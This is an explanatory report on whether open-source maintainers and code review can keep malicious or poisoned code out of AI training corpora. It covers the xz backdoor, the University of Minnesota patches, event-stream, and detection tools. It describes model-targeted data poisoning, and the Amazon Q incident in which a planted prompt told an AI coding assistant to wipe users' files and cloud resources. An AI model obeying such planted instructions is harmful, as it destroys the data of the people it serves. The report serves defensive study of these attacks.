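# Whether open-source maintainers can act as gatekeepers for the code that trains AI models

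## How public code becomes training data, and what maintainers control

Developers of open-source software publish its source code, the text that programmers write, under terms that let anyone read, copy and change it. Much of this code is on GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns. AI developers copy the code in bulk to build a training corpus, the body of code on which they train language models. Anyone can publish code, including people who mean harm, and a corpus builder who copies millions of projects cannot read them all.

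Open-source maintainers are people with the right to accept changes into a project or to publish its releases. People often assume that someone else has already reviewed the code, and if maintainers reject bad code, a corpus of their projects should be fairly clean. Whether it is depends partly on where maintainers are involved between a programmer writing code and that code entering the corpus.

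### From a developer's machine to a corpus

Suppose Ana, a developer, has written dates.py, a short file that converts dates between formats, and wants to add it to a spreadsheet library that other people maintain. She works in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. She records her new file in that history as a commit, a single change with its own identifying code, stored so far only on her laptop.

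Ana doesn't have permission to change the library's repository on GitHub, so she makes a fork, a copy under her own account, and uploads ("pushes") her commit there. Anyone can fork a public repository, and the fork's owner controls access to it, according to GitHub's *Forks*. GitHub's *Pull requests* makes clear that pushing to a fork doesn't require permission from the original project. dates.py is now public, and nobody except Ana has looked at it.

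Next she opens a pull request, a proposal that the library adopt her change. The maintainers see her description, her commits, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, the results of automated tests and any alerts from code-scanning tools. They can merge the change, ask for a better version, refuse it or leave it unanswered. If they merge it, dates.py is added to the default branch. A repository can have many branches, or parallel lines of work, but only one default branch, which is the main line.

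According to GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*, pull requests exist so that the default branch holds only "finished and approved work". In practice, any maintainer can usually commit directly to the default branch or merge their own pull request without review, unless the project's maintainers have set rules against it. A project's maintainer governance is its rules and habits about who may change the code, who must review changes and who may publish releases, and many projects have almost none.

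Maintainers periodically publish a release, a numbered version for other people to use. They usually upload it to a registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which developers install packages. The registry keeps its own copy of the code, which may not match the repository. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, compared the two for 24,944 updates to heavily downloaded packages in four registries. In 24.9% of the updates, they found at least one file or changed line with no counterpart in the repository. Many of these differences had an innocent cause, such as a build tool generating files. But anyone with publishing rights can release code that isn't in the repository.

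The crawler, a program that visits repositories and copies them, comes last. Corpus builders usually take a snapshot, a copy of the repositories as they stood on one date. For Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a public corpus drawn from 224 million GitHub repositories, the crawler copied each default branch once, without its history. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) also used only the latest commit on each repository's main branch. If the maintainers merged dates.py before the crawler visited, the file is a candidate for the corpus. This kind of crawler copies code on the default branch even if no release ever includes it, and misses code that exists only in a registry's copy.

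### What a maintainer can and cannot decide

A maintainer decides what enters one project and its releases. They can refuse a change, require a second reviewer, delete something harmful after it has been added, and choose who else gets the same powers. Owners can also have a whole repository removed from some training datasets. Hugging Face, for example, accepts removal requests from developers and applies them before each new version of its dataset.

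Maintainers have this control only within their own project. If the spreadsheet library's maintainers refuse dates.py, they can't stop Ana from leaving it in her fork, putting it in a new repository that she alone maintains, or uploading it to a registry as a package under an unused name. A corpus builder may happen to filter out some of these copies. The crawler for The Stack v3 downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark), which would exclude most refused changes that remain in obscure forks. That rule does not apply to repositories that people start from scratch.

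When maintainers delete harmful code from their project, forks made while it was there can keep it. If they make a public repository private, GitHub leaves its public forks public, and if they delete the repository, an active fork becomes the head of the network. Maintainers keep some control over forks through any push rules on the original repository, which block certain uploads and also apply to its forks. But these rules screen for things like file type and size, and cannot detect what the code is for.

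An attacker's options follow from these limits. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) divides them into starting a malicious project from scratch, publishing under a name that people will confuse with a legitimate one (typosquatting is the best-known form), and subverting a legitimate project. Only subversion requires the attacker to get past the maintainers or obtain something that belongs to them. Even then, the attacker does not have to submit a pull request that a maintainer could refuse. An attacker can steal a maintainer's account, or become a maintainer, as the person behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz did.

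### Three kinds of poisoned code

"Poisoned code" can refer to different kinds of malicious code, meaning code that someone added on purpose to do harm.

Malware harms whoever runs it. For example, a package might format phone numbers correctly but, when installed, also send the passwords saved on the developer's machine to a stranger.

A planted vulnerability is a deliberate flaw made to look like an ordinary bug. For example, a contributor might submit a new album page to a photo-sharing project and deliberately leave out the check, used on every other page, that the visitor is allowed to see the album. Running the code does no harm in itself, but the contributor can later use the gap to look through other people's pictures on sites that have installed the software. Anyone who notices the missing check will probably assume the contributor was careless.

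Model-targeted poison is content that someone publishes to change what a model learns. For example, someone might publish a set of small sample projects that all protect passwords with an obsolete method and present it as good practice. The author hopes that, even if nobody runs the projects, a model will learn the method from them and suggest it to programmers who have never seen them.

A defence that works against one of these can fail against another. A malware scanner looks for suspicious behaviour, such as reading saved passwords or contacting an unknown server. The album page does neither, so the scanner doesn't flag it. A reviewer who knows the photo project is more likely to catch the problem, because they may notice that the page lacks a check the other pages have. The attacker also can't easily avoid review, because a vulnerability is worth planting only in software that people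 use, and such software tends to have a maintainer.

Model-targeted poison can work without any users, as long as a crawler copies it. Its author can keep it in personal repositories that no one else reviews. Even a reviewer might see only working code that uses a dated method, as much legitimate code does. The corpus builder is better placed than any maintainer to intervene here, but can't help a developer who installs the phone-number package. A registry that deletes that package protects future users, but the source code stays available if it is also in a GitHub repository.

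The author's aim matters less once the code is in a corpus. A model can learn from malware or a planted vulnerability even if the author never thought about AI. Hugging Face warns that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code, and that people could use models trained on it to generate malware. But the author's aim does affect the route the code takes into the corpus, and therefore whether any maintainer could have stopped it.

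### Three claims to test

The belief that maintainers keep bad code out of training data assumes that the code in a corpus went through review, that review catches malicious changes, and that it catches them before a crawler copies the code. Evidence can support or undermine each assumption separately.

The available figures on how much code was reviewed come from populations that only partly resemble a training corpus. Imtiaz and Williams traced the changes in 24,610 package updates to individual commits, then checked GitHub for signs that a second person had handled each commit. Review covered all of the changes in 11.0% of updates and none in 36.5%. In the median update, it covered 27.2% of the changes. Imtiaz and Williams observed that maintainers tend to review outsiders' changes, while their own often go unreviewed.

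These figures date from 2021, and the test for review was lenient. A commit counted as reviewed if one account opened the pull request and another merged it, whether or not anybody read the code. About 40% of the commits that passed did so only because a different account had merged or committed them. For npm, the method also undercounted some reviewed code because it could not trace code that a build tool had translated from another language. The sample came from the thousand most downloaded packages in each registry, a small fraction of any corpus with 224 million repositories.

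Smaller projects often have nobody to review code. *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2025) reports that 15,405 of 36,226 research software repositories on GitHub (43%) had a single contributor. The most common kind of repository had one developer, three commits and no current activity. Pull request counts give a rougher indication. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered 215 million closed pull requests from around 24 million repositories, a number equal to roughly one-ninth of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3. The two repository counts come from different years and use different methods, so the fraction is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a closed pull request doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully.

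The Stack v3 does not show how the code on a repository's default branch got there. It lists a pull request count for each repository, but the count covers only requests that were open at the time of the crawl.

The amount of code to review is growing fast. GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests across public and private repositories in the year to 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that developers pushed code more often in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, some 110 million of them. The number of people willing to review them has probably not grown as quickly.

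It is harder to measure how often reviewers reject the malicious changes they see. Failures are undercounted because a planted vulnerability that gets through review looks like any other code until someone finds it. Some successes also go uncounted, because a reviewer may reject a malicious change for being sloppy without suspecting malice. An estimate based on publicly known cases could therefore be too high or too low.

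Refusing malicious code before merging always comes soon enough for a crawler that copies only default branches. (The refused pull request remains on GitHub, and a builder could collect it separately. Lozhkov and colleagues collected pull requests but dropped those that nobody had approved or merged.) Discovering the code after merging helps only if the maintainers remove it before the crawler arrives, so the time to removal, measured from the code's publication, matters. If a builder copies GitHub once every two years, and malicious code appears at a moment unrelated to the crawl and stays up for a week, the chance that the snapshot includes it is 7 in 730, or about 1%. If it stays up for a year, the chance is one half. When several builders copy on different dates, at least one of them is more likely to have the code, and deleting it from the repository afterwards does not delete it from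 their snapshots.

Maintainers keep out a fraction *r* × *c* × *t* of malicious code, where *r* is the share that is reviewed at all, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *t* is the chance that a catch comes in time. With invented values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, they would stop only a fifth of it, even though none of the three values is very low.

The *r* in this product also differs from the review rate for code in general, because attackers choose where they publish and can be expected to avoid careful reviewers when their purpose allows it. When attackers publish model-targeted poison in their own repositories, *r* is zero, and better reviewing at other projects does not change that.

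## What code review catches when a malicious change is submitted

Whether code review catches a malicious change depends partly on who the reviewers are. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has an unusually large group of them. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where anyone can comment. Each part of the kernel, such as networking or the drivers for one kind of device, has its own maintainers, who accept or refuse patches. They send the accepted patches to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder, who merges them into the main version.

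Linux kernel reviewers have a lot of code to read. In *Trust and the Linux development model*, senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2024) counted 79,662 commits in 2021, about 218 a day. Brauner (2021), a kernel maintainer, wrote that the quality and quantity of review could be "vastly different" from one part of the kernel to another.

Many projects also run automated checks on every change. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes the usual ones. The system checks that the program still compiles, then runs tests of its existing features. Some projects add fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of machine-made inputs, often for about ten minutes, to see whether any crash it. These checks aren't designed to find code that works but shouldn't be there, such as a secret password that lets an attacker log in. The album page with the missing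 permission check would probably pass too. The tests would confirm that the owner can see the album, but none would fail unless someone had written one to check that a stranger can't.

A human reviewer might notice the missing check but can't investigate every patch in depth. In a comment under Edge's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), the reader wtarreau pointed out that verifying a bug fix means repeating the analysis behind it, which is very slow. If everyone in the chain did this, wtarreau argued, Linux would barely have got past its early versions. Reviewers therefore give contributors some trust, and contributors risk their reputations if they abuse it.

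On a small project, one person may review changes, merge them and publish releases, all in their spare time. They may have few automated tests and no colleague to ask about an unfamiliar part of the code.

### The University of Minnesota experiment

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, secretly tested the Linux kernel's reviewers. They submitted patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce more serious flaws, and later called these patches "hypocrite commits". They used two invented identities, George Acosta and James Bond, against the kernel's rules for contributors.

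The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers that included Greg Kroah-Hartman, gave the fullest account of how reviewers responded. In its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), the board found five patches submitted under the two false names.

| Sent in 2020 | Name used | First reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
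| 4 August | James Bond | None | The maintainer got to it weeks later and ignored it, because developers knew by then that the name was false |
| 9 August | James Bond | 7 hours | Maintainers recognised a copy of an earlier bad patch and rejected it |
| 20 August | George Acosta | 7 days | The maintainer accepted it, and it turned out to be correct |
| 20 August | George Acosta | 4.5 hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored |
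| 21 August | James Bond | 6 days | The driver's maintainer found it incorrect and suggested another approach, and the sender apologised |

The patch of 4 August wasn't part of the experiment. The researchers said it was a genuine fix they had sent by accident from a computer set up with the false name. The patch that a maintainer accepted was supposed to be harmful, but the researchers had misunderstood that part of the kernel and had written a valid change. Kernel developers later removed it anyway because of the false name. The other three patches had real flaws, and none reached the kernel.

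The researchers, Wu and Lu (2020), had described the experiment quite differently in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They wrote that they sent three incorrect patches, each under five lines long, and waited for a maintainer to indicate that each one looked good. They then immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. On this account, the flaws got past the reviewers, and the researchers had to keep them out of the kernel. Wu and Lu said they didn't blame any individual maintainer, and recommended better testing tools and more people to do the work.

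The board's account is hard to reconcile with this. According to the board, reviewers found fault with the flawed patches themselves, and in one case the sender never acted on the reviewer's suggestions. The two sides also disagree about the patch that a maintainer accepted. Wu and Lu's paper presented it as incorrect, and Mason and colleagues could not see why. Wu and Lu also wrote that none of their bug-introducing patches had become a commit, but this one, which they had meant to be harmful, did.

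Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as catching a flaw. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers rejected the three patches, but not always because of the planted bugs. A reviewer can reject a patch for some other mistake and never see the planted one. For a training corpus, that still counts as a success, because the code stays out. But it is weak evidence that reviewers would reject a neater patch with the same flaw.

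At least one of the planted flaws may not have been real. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, error27 (2021) recalled catching some bugs in one of the patches and then hearing from the researchers that the review had missed another. error27 told them that it wasn't a bug, because the surrounding code already prevented the problem, but the researchers still thought it was.

Everyone involved had a stake in the dispute, including the board, whose members were judging their own community's reviewers. But the board's account is easier to check because it links to the original emails. The University of Minnesota also accepted that account in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), adding one point about an unrelated set of patches. By then the researchers had withdrawn their paper.

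Three patches are too few to measure how good the reviewers are. If reviewers miss a fraction *m* of such patches, they have a (1 − *m*)³ chance of stopping all three. Reviewers who miss half would still stop all three 12.5% of the time, so a perfect score would not be very surprising. The chance drops to 5% only when *m* is about 0.63. The three patches also weren't typical of what a careful attacker would send. One was a copy of a patch that developers already knew was bad, and all three came from strangers using free email accounts.

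Some kernel developers made similar points. A commenter on LWN (2021) doubted that the emails about three patches would reveal much about how maintainers handle malicious ones. Viro (2021) thought the review process had "very real problems", but that the paper lacked the data needed to examine them. In his slides on the affair, Greg KH put "Our development model works!" directly above "We got lucky".

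### Honest mistakes as a guide to planted vulnerabilities

The affair led, more or less by accident, to a much larger check of the kernel's code review. In April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another University of Minnesota researcher, sent a faulty patch. Edge recounts that one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman thought it was part of a new round of the experiment. He told maintainers to reject anything from the university by default, and prepared reverts of 190 of its commits that they had accepted in earlier years.

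He was wrong about the motive. The university later said Pakki's group had sent its April patches in good faith, though it conceded they were unnecessary and of poor quality. The reviewers had spotted bad code but couldn't tell from it whether its author was malicious or careless.

Kernel developers then re-reviewed 435 past commits connected with the university and found that 349 were correct. Another 39 needed to be removed or replaced, and other developers had already fixed or reversed 25 more. Of the remaining 22, 12 affected code that was no longer in the kernel, nine predated the research group, and one was a faulty commit whose author had asked for its removal. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board had thanked 85 people for helping.

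The 39 include George Acosta's valid patch, which leaves 38 faulty commits that stayed in the kernel until someone had a reason to look again. Adding the 25 and the one that its author withdrew gives 64 out of 435, so about 15% were wrong when maintainers accepted them. (Greg KH's figure is about 20%, which is higher than the total from the board's categories.) By contrast, *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which the researchers published during the re-review, described the 190 patches it covered as all correct when submitted, as far as they could tell.

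According to the board's timeline, the group sent most of its patches between April 2018 and June 2020, and Greg KH says the last corrections to these mistakes reached the main version on 20 May 2021. A faulty commit from the final batch would have been in the kernel for about 11 months, and one from the first batch for up to three years. If a corpus builder copied the kernel every two years, a flaw that lasted 11 months would have a 46% chance of being in a snapshot, and one that lasted more than two years would certainly be in at least one.

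Kernel developers also routinely correct earlier commits. In 2021, 13,587 commits, or 17% of the total, were labeled as fixes. About a quarter of these were for bugs that developers caught before the final release, which suggests that the rest were for bugs that had already reached users. Greg KH was counting bugs of every kind, most of which might be useless to an attacker. The 17% also isn't the share of bad commits that reviewers miss, because a fix made in 2021 may correct a commit from many years earlier.

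Even so, honest mistakes are a useful guide to planted vulnerabilities, because the same clues can expose both in review, in testing or when someone later reads the code. A reviewer who overlooks a permission check that a programmer forgot will probably also overlook one that someone left out on purpose.

The comparison is less reliable for how long a flaw survives. Planted flaws may last longer than honest mistakes, because an attacker can choose a kind of flaw that people rarely notice. But the attacker probably also wants the flaw to be in widely used software, where it may be found sooner. Almost all of the Minnesota patches were for obscure drivers, in code that runs only when something has gone wrong, and mistakes there may last longer than in a busier part of the kernel.

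Other differences between planted flaws and honest mistakes help people find the planted ones sooner. An attacker who uses a planted flaw may leave traces that lead investigators to it. After discovering one malicious change, people also have a reason to recheck everything else by the same author, as the kernel developers did, but they don't normally do this after an honest mistake.

### Malicious pull requests in 2025 and 2026

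Recent attacks give some idea of how code review works when the person submitting a change intends harm. One attack targeted ETHcode, an add-on to the code editor Visual Studio Code for writing software for the Ethereum blockchain. ReversingLabs, a security company, discovered the attack and reconstructed it.

On 17 June 2025, someone proposed modernising ETHcode, an extension that had not been updated for nine months, in a pull request with 43 commits and about 4,000 changed lines. A member of 7finney, the organisation behind the extension, and GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, both reviewed the code. They asked for minor changes and found nothing suspicious, and the request was merged. Two malicious lines made the extension load a package from outside the project. The harmful code was in that package, so it was not among the lines under review.

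The reviewers did have a clue, because the account that sent the pull request had been created that same day and had no history. ETHcode had nearly 6,000 installs, and Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically unless users turn this off. Microsoft had removed the extension from its marketplace by 26 June, nine days after the pull request, and 7finney released a clean version on 1 July. A crawler that visited during those two weeks could have copied the two lines, but not the harmful package, which was never in the repository.

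The attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, involved many more users. Amazon publishes the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension as open source. On 17 July 2025 it released version 1.84.0, which included an instruction for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker claims to have simply submitted a pull request. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker said the pull request dated from 13 July and had led to administrator access "on a silver platter".

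The malicious code may have had no reviewer, in which case the incident was not a failure of review. CyberInsider reports that a researcher named Bargury searched GitHub's event logs and found no trace of the pull request. AWS (2025), the Amazon division responsible for the extension, said that the attacker had used an access token, a kind of password for software, to commit the code, and that an automated process had then included it in a release.

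Security researchers noticed the problem before Amazon did. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), they reported it on 23 July, six days after the release, and Amazon published a clean version the next day. The extension had more than 964,000 installs by then, but that is a running total, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. AWS said that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running.

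PolinRider, a campaign that researchers attribute to North Korea's Lazarus Group, targeted larger projects. OpenSourceMalware's *TasksJacker DPRK Attack Compromises GitHub Users Via VS Code Tasks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the attackers used stolen GitHub accounts to fork popular projects, add malware and propose the changes to the original maintainers. The researchers found 31 infected forks of projects including Visual Studio Code, the web framework Rails and the data tool Apache Superset.

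Three malicious pull requests reportedly succeeded, all in repositories belonging to an organisation called Softvence. Two more, against prisma-examples and prisma-zod-generator, were still open when outsiders at OpenSourceMalware found them and warned the maintainers.

Large projects did not necessarily refuse the other 26 or more, because an infected fork doesn't always lead to a pull request that somebody reviews. But OpenSourceMalware's list includes no merges into any of the famous projects. The stolen accounts also made the requests harder to judge. Checking the account's age might have made a maintainer suspicious of the ETHcode request, but would have helped less with an account that a real developer had been using for years. Pull requests were a small part of the campaign. Most of the 4,367 infected repositories in OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since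 March* (2026) belonged to individual developers, and the malware spread through their own accounts.

Some attackers don't need anyone to merge their pull requests. A project's automated checks may start as soon as a stranger opens one, and if the maintainers have configured those checks badly, the stranger's code can run with access to the project's passwords. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026) describes an attacker who tried to exploit this by opening over 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified the campaign on 2 April 2026, but Wiz traced its start to 11 March.

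*New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* (VPNCentral, 2026) cites Wiz figures showing that fewer than 10% of more than 450 attempted attacks succeeded. The attacker still compromised at least two npm packages, across 106 versions. Where automated checks ran before review, a careful reviewer could not have prevented the attack. GitHub advises running checks on outsiders' pull requests without access to passwords or permission to change the project.

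### Automated and AI reviewers

AI systems can read far more pull requests than people can, and some companies already use them to look for attacks. Datadog (2026), which makes software for monitoring computer systems, uses language models to help screen nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week. It reported finding malicious requests in two of its public repositories in early 2026. They came from hackerbot-claw, an AI agent that was attacking projects' automated checks. This shows that AI screening can catch real attacks, but a company can't count the ones it misses. Copilot, by contrast, approved the malicious ETHcode request, and two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a detection rate.

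Kokkonis and colleagues evaluated Lily, a tool that extends fuzzing and doesn't use a language model. Lily looks for backdoors, hidden features that give an attacker access when they enter a secret input. It first runs the new version of a program on a set of ordinary inputs and records the kinds of requests the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Then it tries new inputs. If one causes an unusual combination of requests, Lily runs the old version on the same input. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently, because that means the latest change is responsible.

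In tests on 13 popular open-source projects, with ten minutes for each run, Lily caught an average of 90% of backdoored commits and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones. On whole releases, it caught 83% and raised false alarms on 4.3% of safe ones. The commit result covers 432 safe commits but only 13 backdoored ones, some from real attacks and some artificial. Each went through 20 trials, which indicates how consistently Lily catches those 13 but not how well it would catch other kinds of backdoor.

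The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, since nearly all changes are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 pull requests a week and one of them is malicious. At Lily's rates for commits, a checker would have a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one and would also flag about 20 harmless ones. Someone could reasonably read all of these. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 500 harmless ones, and the staff might soon start approving flagged changes without much thought.

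Lily also works only if a fuzzer can run the program and the program's behaviour changes in a way Lily can observe. It would probably not flag the album page, because the program makes much the same requests to the operating system whether it shows the pictures to their owner or to a stranger. It would also have no reason to flag sample projects that teach an obsolete way to protect passwords, because they do what they appear to do.

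## How attackers have become maintainers

Maintainers can often change a project's code without having it reviewed, so someone who wants to plant malicious code may try to become one. The best-documented case is the attack on xz Utils, a set of file-compression programs that many versions of Linux depend on.

### The takeover of xz Utils

Lasse Collin had worked on xz and its predecessor since 2005, and by 2021 he was maintaining it almost alone, without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) traces the attack to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless settings file to the project's mailing list. More patches followed, and Collin first merged one on 7 February 2022.

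The main check at this stage was Collin's reading of each patch, and there was probably nothing for him to catch. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) knew of no malicious content in the first contributions. Jia Tan was also building a reputation elsewhere. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist site, credits the same account with over 500 patches to several projects.

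In April 2022 someone calling themself Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that patches were taking too long. In May a second person, Dennis Ens, joined in. On 8 June Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded everyone that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and, in the same message, suggested that Collin hand the project over to someone else. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

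Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that some of the accounts had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days earlier. (Users can replace these keys, so the accounts themselves may have been older.)

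Collin handed over control gradually. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, was merging commits directly by 30 December, and published a first release on 18 March 2023. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of Google's fuzzing service so that its bug reports went to Jia Tan. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a place Jia Tan controlled.

Nothing required Collin to find out who Jia Tan was, and he had no fellow maintainer who might have objected. A check might not have raised suspicion anyway, because Jia Tan's record showed a helpful contributor with more than a year of sound work on the project.

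Collin kept reviewing the code. After the attack, he went through the commits one by one and published his notes on the website of Tukaani, the group that hosts xz. They describe a fairly ordinary working relationship. Collin had fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reversed a change he disliked, and accepted some others only because Jia Tan kept insisting. But he never reviewed one folder of GitHub settings, and in May 2023 a mistake reached the default branch because his chat comments came slightly too late and Jia Tan could merge changes without waiting for him.

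On 23 February 2024, nearly 14 months after gaining that power, Jia Tan merged files containing a backdoor and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The backdoor affected SSH, a common way to log in to a server from another computer. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

Several safeguards could still have stopped the release from reaching users, but none of them did:

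- **A second reviewer.** The project didn't require one, and the files that held most of the backdoor weren't in a form that a person could read.
- **Signatures.** Jia Tan had signed the release. The signature was genuine, because it showed only that an authorised maintainer had published the files.
- **Linux distributions.** Groups such as Debian and Fedora assemble complete operating systems from other people's software, and their packagers decide which versions to include. Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version on 26 February.
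- **Error reports.** On 4 March, Red Hat's systems began reporting memory errors in xz. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix, then released version 5.6.1 with an updated backdoor on 9 March.

Little-known accounts, one of them in the name of Hans Jansen, then urged Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and it did so on 27 March.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, reported the backdoor privately the next day. While working on performance, Freund had noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power. In the public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund recorded a rejected login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and wrote "I am *not* a security researcher". Most distributions that had adopted the two versions had put them only in pre-release systems, so the backdoor had not yet spread widely.

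Jia Tan may not have been malicious from the start. Securelist considers three explanations: a team, one person with several identities, or a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. The malicious commits came at unusual hours for the account, which could mean that someone else was using it or that the same person was in a hurry. If Jia Tan was honest until 2024, even a thorough background check in 2022 would have found nothing.

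### What a crawler would have copied from xz

The attacker divided the backdoor between the repository and the release archives, the packaged files that distributions download. Most of it was in two binary test files in the repository. Binary files hold data for programs rather than text for people, and xz legitimately needs them because its tests use sample compressed files. The code that activated the backdoor was only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* confirms that this code was never in the repository and describes the test files as harmless without it.

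The clearest sabotage in readable text was a single stray character in a build file. It stopped xz from using Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do if someone takes control of it. Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the character to a commit that Jia Tan had dated 26 February, and Collin removed it on 30 March. The backdoor later used another readable change in the repository, a speed improvement that Hans Jansen had proposed in June 2023, though Cox notes that the change could have been innocent on its own.

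A corpus builder who copied only text from the default branch in March 2024 would therefore have collected the stray character and the speed improvement, but none of the code that let the attacker in. If a builder copies the repository every two years, the chance of copying it during the 33 days when the stray character was present is about 4.5%. Even then, a model would probably learn very little from one misplaced character. The same copy would have contained a lot of Jia Tan's useful work, most of which Collin later judged to be fine.

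Copies of the backdoor remained available after it was removed from xz. GitHub disabled the repository soon after Freund's warning, but Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, linked to a mirror that still had the malicious files. GitHub made the repository available again on 9 April. Collin considered deleting the eight malicious commits from its history but decided to leave them. A dataset builder who collects full histories and keeps binary files could therefore still collect them. Freund had also attached the extracted script to the warning so that others could study it, so a corpus that includes security mailing lists might contain more of the backdoor than one that includes xz.

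The text on the default branch stayed mostly clean because Jia Tan was targeting computers that ran xz and had to hide the malicious code from anyone who might read the repository. Someone who wanted to influence a model would instead need to put readable text where a crawler would find it. With Jia Tan's rights, they could have merged such text at any time for more than a year without Collin's approval, though he might have noticed it afterwards.

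### Neglected and abandoned packages

The xz attacker spent more than two years on the project. The process was much shorter at event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 npm packages, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream*. Event-stream had over 1.5 million downloads a week, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. But Snyk's *malicious code found in npm package event stream* reports that it had received only cosmetic edits for a couple of years.

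In 2018 an account named right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr agreed. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* adds that right9ctrl had first made a series of meaningful contributions. On 9 September (4 September according to CNCF), right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that installed a second package, flatmap-stream, which contained code for stealing cryptocurrency. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code targeted developers of the Copay wallet application and had no effect anywhere else, so most people who installed it would have seen nothing wrong.

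npm removed both malicious versions on 26 November, 78 days after the release. It acted on the day its security team heard about them, but someone had raised the problem about a week earlier, as the hosts of the podcast Changelog recalled in an interview with Tarr. According to *stamping on eventstream*, the attack came to light only because the malicious code used an outdated cryptographic function and an outsider noticed.

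A crawler would probably have missed this malware as well. npm found it in the version of flatmap-stream that developers installed from the registry, whereas CNCF describes the package's two files on GitHub as innocent-looking. The code of event-stream itself would have shown at most a new dependency.

The longest-lasting takeover is also the one with the fewest published details. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) studied 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. One was a malicious version of rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that someone had taken over. It was available for 1,216 days (about three years and four months) before anybody publicly reported it. The median for all the packages was 67 days and the mean was 209. Ohm and colleagues don't say how the new owner got control, who discovered the malware, or whether the malware was in a public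 repository. If it was, a builder who copied that repository every two years would have collected it.

When an attacker instead steals an account, the real maintainer is still around and may notice a release they didn't make. In August 2026, a malicious version of arrayref, a package for the Rust programming language, was available for only about 86 minutes, according to RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026). Rust Blog's *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (2026) blamed a compromised computer or stolen credentials. One case can't establish a pattern, but takeovers could plausibly last longer because people expect the new maintainer to publish releases.

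### Takeover attempts since 2024

Two and a half weeks after Freund's warning, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reported a similar attempt. OpenJS hosts JavaScript projects, and OpenSSF works on open-source security across many languages. Their joint alert, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), describes a series of similar emails sent under different names. The senders asked OpenJS to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular project, and wanted to become its maintainers although they had done little work on it.

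OpenJS gave none of them special access. Its staff also saw a similar pattern at two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency. The alert doesn't name any of the three projects, so outsiders can't judge how serious the attempts were.

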